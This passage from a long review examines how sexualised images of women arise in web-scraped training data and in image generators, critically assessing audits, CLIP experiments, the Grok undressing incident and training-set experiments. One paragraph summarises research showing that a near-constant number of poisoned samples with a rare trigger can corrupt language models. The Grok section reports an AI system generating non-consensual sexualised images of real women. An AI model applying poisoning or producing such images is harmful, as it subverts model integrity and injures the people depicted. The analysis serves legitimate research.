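That is the closest the study comes to a breakdown by gender, and it suggests that sexual captions accompany pictures of women more often than pictures of men. But the tool's makers trained it to detect hatred of women and immigrants in particular, so it would probably give a lower score to an equally pornographic caption about a man.

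### Why women might predominate

The simplest explanation is that the adult industry publishes more pictures of women than of men, because it sells mostly to men, and that scraping the web reproduces the imbalance. This is probably a large part of the answer, but there is little direct evidence for it. LAION's table has the web address of every picture, so a researcher could sample adult sites from it and count the women and men they show, but none of the audits did this. Art offers a rough parallel, since female nudes far outnumber male ones in WikiArt, and that imbalance began long before the web.

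Search engines may have contributed to the sexualised pictures of women in the older datasets, ImageNet and Tiny Images. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites research that found a search for "person" returns mostly men and shows women in more objectified ways. ImageNet and Tiny Images both started from search results, and ImageNet's workers checked only whether the noun applied to each image. A search for a neutral noun could therefore have left either dataset with ordinary pictures of men and sexualised pictures of women. Search engines can't explain the pornography in LAION-400M, because LAION collected its images directly from web pages.

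A third possibility is that people who upload pornography describe the woman in detail in the caption ("Latina", "mom", "nun") and don't mention the man. Girrbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Wolfe and Caliskan that fits this idea. CLIP tended to match pictures of white, middle-aged men with "a photo of a person", but pictures of women with a phrase that stated their gender. It probably learned this from captions that mention gender mainly when the person is a woman.

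Captions like these explain why words for women lead to pornography, but they don't by themselves explain why the pornography shows women, since a picture of a couple shows the man whether or not the caption mentions him. The captions could still have affected which pictures got into LAION-400M, because a detailed description helps a picture pass the CLIP filter. No one has tested whether pictures of women passed more often for this reason.

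Detectors wrongly flag pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, which can inflate the gap between the two in an automated audit. These errors affect only the count, so they can't explain what people saw when they looked at the pictures themselves.

For LAION-400M, the supply of pornography is probably the main reason, though captions may have played a part. Counting the women and men in explicit pictures before and after CLIP filtering could separate the two effects.

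### Ethnicity

The caption counts for "Latina" and "desi" suggest that sexual content is especially common with words for women from certain places. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* cites a similar finding by Bloomberg News, that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data had explicit terms. Birhane and colleagues' figure for LAION-400M was 28.2%, but they searched a different dataset and checked the link as well as the caption, so the two figures need not match.

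These rates for a word don't show which women appear in most of the explicit pictures. Suppose a dataset has a million pictures of white women, of which 0.5% are explicit, and 10,000 pictures captioned "Latina", of which 20% are explicit. A picture captioned "Latina" is then 40 times as likely to be explicit as a picture of a white woman, but 5,000 of the 7,000 explicit pictures show white women.

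The real datasets may be similar. White people are the largest group in Girrbach and colleagues' labels, with about 28% of the boxes, four times the share of the next group. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion models produced mostly white and Asian people when prompts for nude or sexual pictures did not mention race. The study attributes this to the training data, which is plausible, but generated pictures are an unreliable guide to the exact proportions in that data.

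The rate of explicit images among those with "Latina" in the caption is also different from the rate among images of Latina women. The caption of a Colombian woman's graduation photograph probably gives her name or the university's, not the word "Latina", so the photograph isn't counted. Websites may use the word mostly to sort pornography.

Ethnicity is hard to label reliably by appearance. Girrbach and colleagues used three models to label the apparent ethnicity of people in a million boxes, taken from pictures with Latin American words, including country names, in their captions. Only 2.7% of the boxes got the label "Latino" from all three models. In the equivalent set for African and African American words, 33.5% got the label "Black" from all three. When two people labelled ethnicity by eye, their agreement was only 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

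### Queer identity terms

Díaz and colleagues at Google ran a small test on LAION-400M to show how their framework might be used. They took captions with terms for sexual and gender identities, and used one classifier to sort the captions by topic and another to detect sexual content in the images. They published the final version of their paper in October 2024.

The top three topics for "lesbian" were all pornographic. "Gay" and "bisexual" each had one pornographic topic in the top three, and "transgender" and "queer" had none. The older word "transsexual", which the researchers describe as generally derogatory, was strongly associated with sexual topics.

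But the top three topics for "heterosexuality" were also all pornographic, so the result is hard to read as a simple difference between queer and straight people. People rarely use the word "heterosexual" to caption ordinary pictures such as wedding photographs, so much of what they do caption with it is pornography. The test didn't include an ordinary word for people, such as "couple" or "neighbour", which would have shown how unusual these rates are.

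The difference between "lesbian" and "gay" is more relevant here, because "lesbian" always refers to women. It is consistent with the idea that pornographic captions single out women, but the evidence is rough. "Gay" also appears in captions about marches, marriage law and women, all of which would lower pornography's rank in the list.

The researchers calculate that filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half the uses of some identity terms, and they suggest adding other pictures to compensate. They don't report error rates for either classifier. If the picture classifier wrongly flags images of two women kissing, for instance, the true share of sexual content would be lower.

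### Explicit images of men

Some of the explicit pictures show men. Heterosexual pornography usually includes a man, gay pornography shows only men, and researchers who ran Q16 on ImageNet found exposed genitals in the "swimming trunks" class. The audits report very little about these pictures, partly because the auditors searched using words for women and looked in classes of women's clothing.

The best clue to how far the explicit images are images of women is that image generators draw nude men less accurately than nude women. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Stable Diffusion models cropped the picture at the waist or otherwise left out the genitals in 54% of cases for nude men and 18% for nude women. When the models did draw genitals on men, they sometimes drew a vulva (in 12% of pictures) or a mixture of male and female genitals, but they never made the opposite mistake with women.

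A model that has seen many nude women and few nude men would behave like this. However, the problem was worst in Epic Realism and DreamShaper, versions of Stable Diffusion that other people had trained on additional pictures. Some of the gap may come from those pictures rather than LAION's. The training data may also contain many pictures of men that are cropped at the waist.

The definition of "explicit" also affects the split between women and men. Many detectors count a woman's bare breasts but not a man's bare chest, so even a dataset with equal numbers of topless women and men would appear to have a large gender gap. Counting only sexual acts, exposed genitals and pictures made as pornography removes most of that problem. It also usually excludes a nude man cropped at the waist.

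### The objection to labelling gender

All of these comparisons require classifying people as women or men, usually from a photograph. Birhane objects to software that does this as unscientific and open to abuse, though her own audit of ImageNet used such software.

Girrbach and colleagues accept much of the objection to labelling gender from photographs. A photograph shows clothes, hair and a face, and these don't establish how a person identifies. A wrong label misgenders someone, and a system with two labels has none for non-binary people. They also worry that labelling on this scale could make one set of social norms look like objective fact.

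They reply that models already treat people differently according to how they look, and that researchers can't trace this to the training data without labels for how the people in it look. They call the labels "perceived gender", use them only for statistics about groups, and release them only on request to researchers who accept conditions that rule out surveillance and commercial profiling.

Perceived gender seems the right measure for this question, because caption writers respond to it and models learn it from the picture. A count based only on captions would avoid guessing gender from appearance, but it would miss many of the men if captions tend to leave them out.

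A public table that combined gender labels, explicit-content scores and web addresses would work as an index of sexual pictures of women, including those posted without their consent. Estimating the share of explicit pictures that show women doesn't require such a table. A few people could label several hundred confirmed explicit pictures by gender, with "unclear" as an option, then publish the totals and delete the individual labels. They would still have to look at pictures of some women who never agreed to be seen.

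## Sexualised output in tests of trained models and in products

Girrbach and colleagues could predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in several trained models from the balance of women and men in LAION-400M, but most of the words they tested were occupations. Other researchers have looked for sexual bias directly, some by measuring how closely a model linked photographs of women with particular phrases, and others by generating pictures of women and men and counting the sexualised ones. In these studies "sexualised" is broader than "explicit" and usually covers underwear and suggestive poses as well as nudity and sexual acts.

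### Emotion and clothing in CLIP models

The most detailed early study, *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022), tested nine CLIP models. OpenAI had trained eight of them on its private collection, and the open-source project OpenCLIP had trained the ninth on LAION-400M. The study adapted psychology experiments on sexual objectification, the treatment of a person as a body or a set of body parts. In such experiments, people tend to attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to women in revealing clothes.

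Psychologists had already made a set of photographs for this purpose. Ten white women posed with angry, sad, happy and neutral expressions, once in a black shirt that covered the chest and once in a black bra. For each emotion, Wolfe and colleagues compared 20 pictures in the shirt with 20 in the bra. They measured how much closer each picture was to texts that named the emotion ("angry woman") than to the same texts without it ("woman"):

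$$s(x) = \overline{\cos}(x, \text{emotion texts}) - \overline{\cos}(x, \text{plain texts}), \qquad d = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{shirt}} - \bar{s}_{\text{bra}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $s$ over all 40 pictures. A positive $d$ means the model linked the emotion more strongly with the women in shirts. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

For strong expressions of anger, $d$ was positive in all nine models and statistically significant in seven. For sadness, it was significant in five. For happiness, most models showed no significant difference, and one linked it more with the women in bras ($d = -1.08$). Wolfe and colleagues suggest that most people in online photographs look happy, so captions seldom mention it, or that "happy" next to a woman in a bra may describe the viewer's pleasure. Both explanations are plausible, but they were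 proposed after the result and nobody has tested them.

Another experiment tested for the same effect in a working product, a captioning program built on CLIP. The program wrote 1,000 captions for each photograph, and the researchers counted words such as "frowning", "sad" and "smiling". These words appeared less than half as often for the women in bras. For angry women in bras, words for anger appeared less than once per 1,000 captions.

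The same women made the same faces in both sets, so the clothes must account for most of the difference, but it is less clear that the difference is about sex. A caption for a photograph of an angry woman in a bra may well mention the bra instead of her expression, just as it could mention a crown if she wore one. A tool that marks the most influential parts of a picture highlighted only the face when the women wore shirts, and the face and chest when they wore bras. That result is consistent with the bras mattering because they are sexual or because they are striking. Photographs of the same women in a striking but unrevealing outfit would have helped to show which explanation is right.

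These two experiments also had no matching set of photographs of men, so they do not show whether the captions would omit a bare-chested man's emotions too.

The model trained on LAION-400M had the largest effect of the nine models for every emotion, at both strong and mild intensity. One of OpenAI's models has the same design, so comparing the two gives a rough comparison of their training datasets.

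| Test | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| Strong anger | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Strong sadness | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| Strong happiness | 0.22 (not significant) | 1.26 |
| Women in science | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Women in medicine | 0.37 (not significant) | 0.86 |
| Women in business | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The last three rows come from the experiment on professional women described below. LAION-400M looks worse in most rows, but one model per dataset is weak evidence. OpenAI trained its eight models on the same pictures and captions, yet their effects for strong sadness ranged from −0.06 to 0.96. A model's design and size evidently matter a great deal, perhaps more than the choice between these two datasets.

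### Photographs of professional women

Wolfe and colleagues also collected 20 photographs of women and 20 of men from Google Images for each of three occupations: scientist, doctor and chief executive. They left out famous people and anything sexually suggestive, then compared how close each photograph was to sexual descriptions, such as "person to kiss", and to job titles, such as "physician".

Eight of the nine models associated photographs of female executives with sexual descriptions significantly more than those of male executives. Seven models did so for doctors and three for scientists. The largest effect size was 1.20, for executives. Psychologists had earlier found this kind of association in people's judgments of scientists, the occupation for which the fewest models showed it.

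The test subtracts one similarity from another, so it can give a positive result for a reason unrelated to sexualisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a photograph of a woman executive a similarity of 0.18 to the sexual phrases and 0.22 to the job titles, and gives a photograph of a man 0.18 and 0.26. The difference is −0.04 for her and −0.08 for him, so the test counts her as more closely associated with sex. But the two photographs are equally close to the sexual phrases, and the whole effect comes from the model associating "chief executive" more strongly with men.

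Some of the business result is probably of this kind, since many studies have found that models associate executives with men. Repeating the test with a harmless phrase, such as "person to have lunch with", would show how much of it is. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that the models treat professional women and men differently, but weaker evidence that they sexualise the women.

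The last experiment compared pictures of girls and boys made by two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the older VQGAN-CLIP. A detector flagged pictures of girls as sexualised far more often than pictures of boys, for which the rate never passed 9%. The researchers did not look at the pictures of minors.

VQGAN-CLIP combines one of OpenAI's CLIP models with a component trained on ImageNet. Neither was trained on LAION data, so the contrast isn't limited to models that were.

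### Women from different countries

Ghosh and Caliskan found a similar contrast in adults while studying which gender and nationality Stable Diffusion 2.1 gives to "a person". They generated 50 front-facing portraits for each of 136 prompts, or 6,800 in all. The model's safety checker replaced some with black squares, many of them in place of portraits of women from Latin America. The researchers then ran the five-class detector on the pictures. The table gives its average scores, which are not shares of pictures.

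| Gender in prompt | Country in prompt | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | None | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Woman | None | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Woman | Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Woman | Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Woman | Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Woman | Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Woman | India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Woman | United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Woman | Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
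| Woman | Britain | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Woman | Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Woman | Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Pictures for "person of nonbinary gender" had an average "sexy" score of 0.10, between those for men and women.

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the model sexualises women of colour, and name Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women. The scores support this for Latin America and Mexico, but not for Egypt, which scored lower than the United States. Ethiopia and Japan scored lower than Britain. The evidence for India is mixed, because its "sexy" score is above the American one but far below its own "neutral" score.

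The figures also contain an error, which must have come from the averaging or the printing. The detector's five scores for each picture add up to 1, so their averages should too, but the two printed for Colombia already add up to 1.24. The exact values therefore deserve little weight. The ranking is easier to believe, because a separate program, the safety checker, withheld 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the pictures and found that those of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American women accentuated the breasts and hips.

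This fits the caption counts, in which "Latina" often appeared with sexual terms. Ghosh and Caliskan think the training data are at least part of the reason, but they don't blame the dataset alone, because the people who rated pictures for the model's makers may have added their own biases.

### Tests of newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 both date from 2022, and people now use much better generators. In January 2026, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model. Its researchers generated 13,200 pictures with each model, half of women and half of men, split equally among three racial groups. The prompts asked for a photograph from the front, and most added one adjective, such as "intelligent" or "unhappy".

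The five-class detector flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men in both models. The researchers also saw more bare necks, shoulders and cleavage in the pictures of women, whatever the adjective. The pattern persisted in the newer model, even though its makers had used detectors to filter the training data. The makers have not disclosed where the data came from.

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (November 2025), Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues used human raters instead of a detector, and their results are less clear-cut. They generated 5,984 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. Freepik says it trained F-Lite on about 80 million images, all marked safe for work. Sixty women and non-binary people in Britain, all regular users of social media, rated 1,200 of the pictures from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe), with three people rating each picture.

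About 22% of the ratings were in the upper half of the scale. The paper's abstract describes these ratings as "explicit content", but the question covered anything nude or sexualised. F-Lite's ratings did not differ significantly from those of Stable Diffusion, so training only on pictures marked safe did not prevent sexualised output. Some pictures may have been wrongly marked safe, or the model may have learned to draw women in revealing clothes from pictures that are safe to view at work.

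The prompts described women, men and non-binary people in flattering, unflattering or neutral terms. Dinkar and colleagues report that women generated from neutral prompts got significantly lower NSFW ratings than women from unflattering prompts, and lower ratings than men from flattering or unflattering ones. They also report that unflattering descriptions, such as "a wide nose", raised the ratings for every gender. According to their summary, the models sexualised non-binary people most.

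The direction of these differences is somewhat uncertain, however. The standard statistics function that the study used normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If Dinkar and colleagues kept that order, their table would mean that women from neutral prompts got higher ratings than the other groups, not lower. The average rating for each group would show which reading is correct, and so would rates for women and men, which the paper's main text does not give.

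The largest published contrast between women and men in a recent test comes from a step after a model's training. Many developers use reward models, which score a picture for quality or for how much people would like it. One of them, PickScore, was trained on the choices of users who clicked on their favourite of several generated pictures. In April 2026, *Bias at the End of the Score* reported a test in which software adjusted the random starting points of three fast generators to get higher scores. The prompts were harmless, such as a person holding a phone.

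With PickScore as the guide, the share of pictures that a detector rated above "neutral" rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of each figure that was bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The generators did not change during the test, so the increase came from the reward model steering them towards sexualised pictures they could already produce.

### Biased detectors judging the output

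Most of these counts rely on detectors that wrongly flag women more often than men, so the bias attributed to the generator may come from the detector instead. This is a serious problem for *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, which acknowledges it but reports no hand check of the flags.

To check the detector, Wolfe and colleagues generated 100 pictures of women and 100 of men with VQGAN-CLIP, using prompts describing adults. Two of the researchers labelled every picture before seeing the detector's results.

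| Judge | Women, sexualised | Men, sexualised |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 47% | 3% |
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |

The detector missed many pictures that the researchers labelled as sexualised, and it missed a larger share of those showing men. This inflated the ratio between women and men to 16 to 1, compared with 7 or 8 to 1 by the researchers' labels. The objection is therefore partly right about the ratio, but the detector did not create the gap, which was even wider in percentage points by the researchers' labels.

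Ghosh and Caliskan cite this check to argue that their detector misses so much that it can only have understated their result. That doesn't hold for comparisons between countries, because a detector that missed half of all sexualised pictures could still give higher scores to Colombian women than to Japanese women in similar clothes. Nobody has tested for that. The check also covered only one old generator, whose pictures were often distorted.

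The detector's known errors are too small to turn equal rates into 47% and 3%. In Leu and colleagues' test, the five-class network wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless photographs of women, and fewer of men. But the test counted only high scores for pornography, and the rate of false flags would be higher with suggestive pictures included.

*Bias at the End of the Score* measured bare skin, which avoids the question of what looks sexual. But a swimmer would score high on this measure, while a fully dressed woman in a suggestive pose would not. Human raters have biases too. The two researchers knew what their study was about, and Dinkar and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately on which pictures were sexualised (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, a few hundred pictures of women and men, rated by people who don't know the purpose of the study, would be better evidence than another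 26,400 pictures scored by the same detector.

### What output can show about the training data

Output tests can show that a model sexualises women more than men, and that this matches what auditors found in the data, but not that the data caused it. Several other steps usually come between a web scrape and a finished picture: selecting the training pictures for beauty, writing new captions, training the text component, tuning the model on people's preferences and filtering the results. A bias could enter at any of these steps. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 differ in nearly all of them, so comparing the two models can't show which step is responsible.

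The training data remain the most likely source of bias in a model that nobody has tuned further, because an image generator learns what "woman" looks like only from its training pictures and captions. A few researchers have tested the effect of explicit pictures directly by training models on data that differ only in the share of such pictures.

Later tuning can also strengthen an existing bias. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) compared two original Stable Diffusion models with the ten most downloaded models on CivitAI, a site where users share their own versions. When prompted only for a woman, the CivitAI models mostly produced nudes, while the men they generated often wore professional clothes. The original models showed the same difference less strongly.

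The comparison is small and gives no rates. It also selects popular versions, and one made for pornography may be popular for that reason. But most of the ten derive from the original models, so anything new in them came from the people who retrained them or merged them with other versions.

### Lensa

Lensa, a photo app, became popular in late 2022 for turning users' selfies into stylised portraits. According to Wolfe and colleagues, it caused public outrage by sexualising pictures of girls and women without their consent, but not pictures of men. They cite an article by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who wrote that the app had undressed her.

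Of the products discussed here, Lensa is probably the one whose sexualised output is most due to training data. Users supplied photographs of their faces and did not ask for nudity, so it had to come from the model or the app. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, a model trained on parts of LAION-5B, and its portraits resemble the images that models produced from neutral prompts in the output tests.

The app's makers also chose the styles and wrote the hidden prompts for them. If they used different styles for women and men, those choices could explain some of the difference between the portraits. Either way, they were responsible for checking the portraits before sending them out. A filter that works badly on a web scrape can still be useful for this, because wrongly withholding a portrait does the user very little harm.

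### Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, which xAI also owns. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it. From late December 2025, many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. They estimate that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

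The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave a higher figure for a wider category. In its random sample of 20,000 images, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised images of women, men or children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share amounts to about three million images in all. The group counted images of people in underwear and swimwear, so many of these images were not strictly explicit.

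The two counts used different samples, definitions and software, so dividing 1.8 million by three million does not reliably show what share of the sexualised images showed women. The real share could be much higher than the resulting 60%, because the smaller count is a deliberate minimum.

Even an exact share of women among the images would reveal little about the model, because users chose whom to undress. If nine requests in ten concerned women, a model that handled every request the same way would still produce nine images of women for every one of a man. X could compare its records of requests with the results to see whether Grok refused less often or removed more clothing when the photograph showed a woman. Outsiders can't do this from the posted images alone.

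The number of images also does not show how many people were victims. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the campaign group did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented. Some people asked for pictures of themselves, and Musk posted one of himself in a bikini. But many women clearly had not agreed. Conger and colleagues quote one who told the account to delete her picture because she had never given permission. They found that the women included influencers, musicians and actresses as well as ordinary users.

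xAI has not published what it trained Grok's image model on, so it is impossible to say how much of this came from pretraining. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of the software LAION used to rate pictures for beauty, notes that nobody outside xAI can know whether Grok relies on that software or on LAION's datasets. A model does need pictures of bodies in its training data to draw them, but holiday photographs and swimwear catalogues would be enough for it to put a woman in a bikini, without any pornography. A filter for explicit images would leave most of those pictures in.

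The uploaded photographs mattered more. A generator that works only from text can usually depict a specific person only if that person is famous enough to appear often in the training data. Grok started from a real photograph, so the result showed a specific woman whom her friends and colleagues could recognise, and removing every explicit picture from the training set would not have protected her.

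Some of the output was also deliberate. TechSpot reports that the previous August, xAI had given Grok a "Spicy Mode" meant to produce NSFW content. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that when the scandal broke, Grok's account posted "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Later events suggest that the post was correct, although a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers had found.

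On 8 January, X limited image generation on the account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said it would stop the account from producing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored such requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A large image model is unlikely to have been retrained in so short a time, so the earlier lack of restrictions was probably the main reason so many of these images appeared on X.

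The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content in private. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of police and other investigations into such images, cites a Wired article from later that year headlined "Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women".

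## Experiments that change the share of unsafe training images

To measure how unsafe training images affect an image generator, researchers have to train the same generator more than once and change only the images. Stability AI came close when it trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the images that LAION's detector had scored as most explicit, but it also changed the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, so either change could explain a difference from version 1. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that version 2.1 still produced nudity in response to test prompts, despite the filtering.

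Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, trace most AI-generated sexual images of real people to a few models whose training data included pornography. They contrast Stable Diffusion 1 with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which was trained on filtered data, and know of no large-scale misuse of DALL-E 2 to make such images. But DALL-E 2 ran only on OpenAI's servers, with filters on prompts and results, while anyone could download Stable Diffusion and switch off its safety checker. These differences may have mattered more than the training data. Outsiders often can't make this comparison because, as Ziv and Sharif point out, developers usually don't disclose their training data in detail.

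### One generator, seven training sets

The most direct experiment so far is reported in *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers collected 7.94 million captioned images and ran the vision-language detector LlavaGuard on them. It labelled 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe, a label that covered nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons and self-harm.

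The pictures came from image generators, mostly FLUX, whose developer, Black Forest Labs, employs Friedrich. The researchers made seven training sets from them by removing or duplicating the unsafe pictures, or by drawing smaller subsets. They then trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters on each set, using the same settings and number of steps.

Each generator produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures. The last column shows how many LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

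| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million (original) | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000, with duplicates | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000, with duplicates | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

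The share of output flagged as unsafe was 16.6% for the generator trained on the cleaned collection and 20.6% for the one trained on the original collection. Only the training images differed, so the increase is evidence that unsafe training images cause unsafe output. Three other detectors, run on the same output, produced rates from 9.2% to 19.3% for the generator trained on the cleaned collection, but with each detector its rate was lower than that of the other generator.

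Training also involves chance, so the researchers trained five generators on the clean set and five on the original one, each from a different random start. Those trained on the clean set averaged between 14.5% and 19.3% unsafe output, and the others between 21.6% and 22.0%. The published table seems to contain a copying error, since for each set its first row and first column hold the same figures. The two ranges don't overlap even when those figures are left out.

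The effect levels off. Raising the unsafe share from 1.2% to 5% added 4.9 percentage points, but raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues describe this with a saturation curve:

$$q(p) = q_0 + \Delta\,\frac{p^n}{K^n + p^n}$$

Here $p$ is the unsafe share of the training set, $q$ is the unsafe share of the output, $q_0$ is the value of $q$ when $p$ is 0%, $\Delta$ is the most that unsafe training images can add to $q$, $K$ is the value of $p$ that adds half of $\Delta$, and $n$ sets the steepness of the curve. The best fit has $q_0 = 16.6\%$, $\Delta = 10.6$ points, $K = 1.2\%$ and $n = 1.16$, which puts the upper limit of $q$ at about 27%.

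The curve adds little to the results in the table. It has four adjustable parameters, and the seven sets cover only four different shares, so it can pass almost exactly through the average result at each share. The researchers also conclude from $K$ that uncurated web data already produces half of the possible effect. But the 1.2% is the unsafe share of a collection of generated pictures, and the share in web data could be quite different.

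### Proportion or count

A filter that misses one in ten explicit images will leave ten times as many in a dataset ten times as large, but they will make up the same share of the dataset. Anyone filtering a very large dataset therefore needs to know whether the number or the share of explicit images matters.

Three of the seven sets had the same unsafe share, 1.2%, but their number of unsafe pictures fell from 96,000 to 12,100 to 1,200. The unsafe share of the output rose from 20.6% to 21.5% and then 23.5%, though it should have fallen if the number mattered. The first increase could be chance, and Friedrich and colleagues attribute the second to the poorer training that 100,000 pictures allow. Two sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but one had 7.94 million pictures in total and the other had 1 million. The smaller set had eight times the unsafe share, and 26.2% of its generator's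 output was unsafe, compared with 20.6% for the larger set.

This result is plausible given how the generator was trained. Each training step used 256 randomly chosen images, so about three were unsafe when the unsafe share was 1.2%, and about 25 when it was 9.6%, regardless of the size of the whole set.

Repetition could have caused the difference in the comparison with 96,000 unsafe pictures. Every generator trained for 100,000 steps, which meant going through the large set about three times and the small one 26 times. To check, the researchers trained a generator for 200,000 steps on a set with a 0.6% unsafe share. Its unsafe output was 18.4% at 100,000 steps and 18.8% at the end, and it stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% from shortly after 100,000 steps.

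By the end, this generator had seen unsafe pictures about 310,000 times. The generator with a 1.2% share had seen them as often in half as many steps, and it scored about 20% on the same prompts. The gap between their scores is small enough to be chance, but the lack of any rise during the extra training is decent evidence against repetition as the explanation. However, this evidence comes from a single generator and covers a doubling of exposure, while the set of 1 million involved an eightfold increase. Nobody has run the experiment at the size of LAION-5B, which is nearly 700 times as large as the biggest of these sets.

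The rule may not hold for everything a model can learn. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that attackers needed almost the same number of planted texts to corrupt small and large language models, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data. One possible reason is that such attacks can rely on a trigger that ordinary texts never use, so clean data does not weaken what the model learns about it. A rare name in a caption might work the same way, though *No Safe Dose* did not test this. If it does, a handful of explicit pictures captioned with one woman's name could affect what a generator draws for that name, however small their share of the training data.

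### Nudity and sexual content

Weapons and drugs make up 37.5% of the 96,000 unsafe pictures, nudity 27.9%, violence 14.3% and sexual content 13.7%. The unsafe pictures are 1.2% of the original collection, so nudity and sexual content together make up about 0.5% of it. LAION's manual check of LAION-400M found a similar share of NSFW pictures, 0.35%, though the definitions differ.

These two categories followed the unsafe share of the training set most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for each. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a category always rises with the unsafe share, by whatever amount. Between the sets with 0% and 9.6% unsafe pictures, nudity in the output rose by 2.4 points, violence by 2.1, sexual content by 1.5 and weapons by 0.8. With the original 1.2%, nudity and sexual content account for 2.6 points of the 4.1-point rise in unsafe output.

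The overall unsafe share is a poor guide to how much sexual material each set contained, because the duplicates came in equal numbers from all nine categories. The sexual share can be worked out from the description of the sets, and Friedrich and colleagues also published output rates by category. The table combines nudity and sexual content.

| Training set | Share of training pictures | Share of output |
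|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million, 0% unsafe | 0% | 5.1% |
| 7.94 million, 1.2% unsafe | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 million, 1.2% unsafe | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| 100,000, 1.2% unsafe | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| 8.24 million, 5% unsafe | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| 8.64 million, 9.6% unsafe | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 million, 9.6% unsafe | 4.0% | 10.3% |

The output rises steadily with the share of sexual material in the training set, which supports the main finding. The two sets with 9.6% unsafe images gave different results because one had much more sexual material than the other.

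The three sets with a 0.5% share provide some evidence against the claim that the count doesn't matter. The generator trained on the full-size set, which had about 40,000 nude and sexual pictures, produced noticeably more such output than the one trained on the set of 1 million, which had about 5,000. With 10,000 pictures from each generator, the gap is too large to be explained by chance in which pictures were generated, though each figure comes from one training run. The gap doesn't show in the overall rates because violence rose as the sets got smaller, from 5.5% of the output for the full-size set to 6.8% for the set of 1 million and 8.6% for the smallest. For sexual content, the share clearly matters, but the number of different pictures may matter somewhat as well.

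### The "17-fold amplification"

Friedrich and colleagues write that 1.2% unsafe training images led to 20.6% unsafe output, "a 17-fold amplification of the input signal". The arithmetic is right, but the 1.2% is a share of the training images, whereas the 20.6% depends on the prompts, nine tenths of which asked for something unsafe.

The same generator produced 0.9% unsafe images when given only the harmless prompts, which is less than the share in its training set. When given only the adversarial prompts, it produced 22.8%, which is 19 times the training share. An even mix of the two would give an amplification of about 10 times. The clean generator produced 16.6% unsafe images even though its training set contained none, so its amplification would be infinite.

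The 4.1-point increase over the clean generator is a much better measure of the effect of the unsafe pictures. It means that when 1.2% of the training set was unsafe, about a fifth of the unsafe output came from those pictures. The researchers estimate that filtering can remove about 35% of unsafe output, but that figure starts from the set with 5% unsafe pictures, which they made by adding duplicates.

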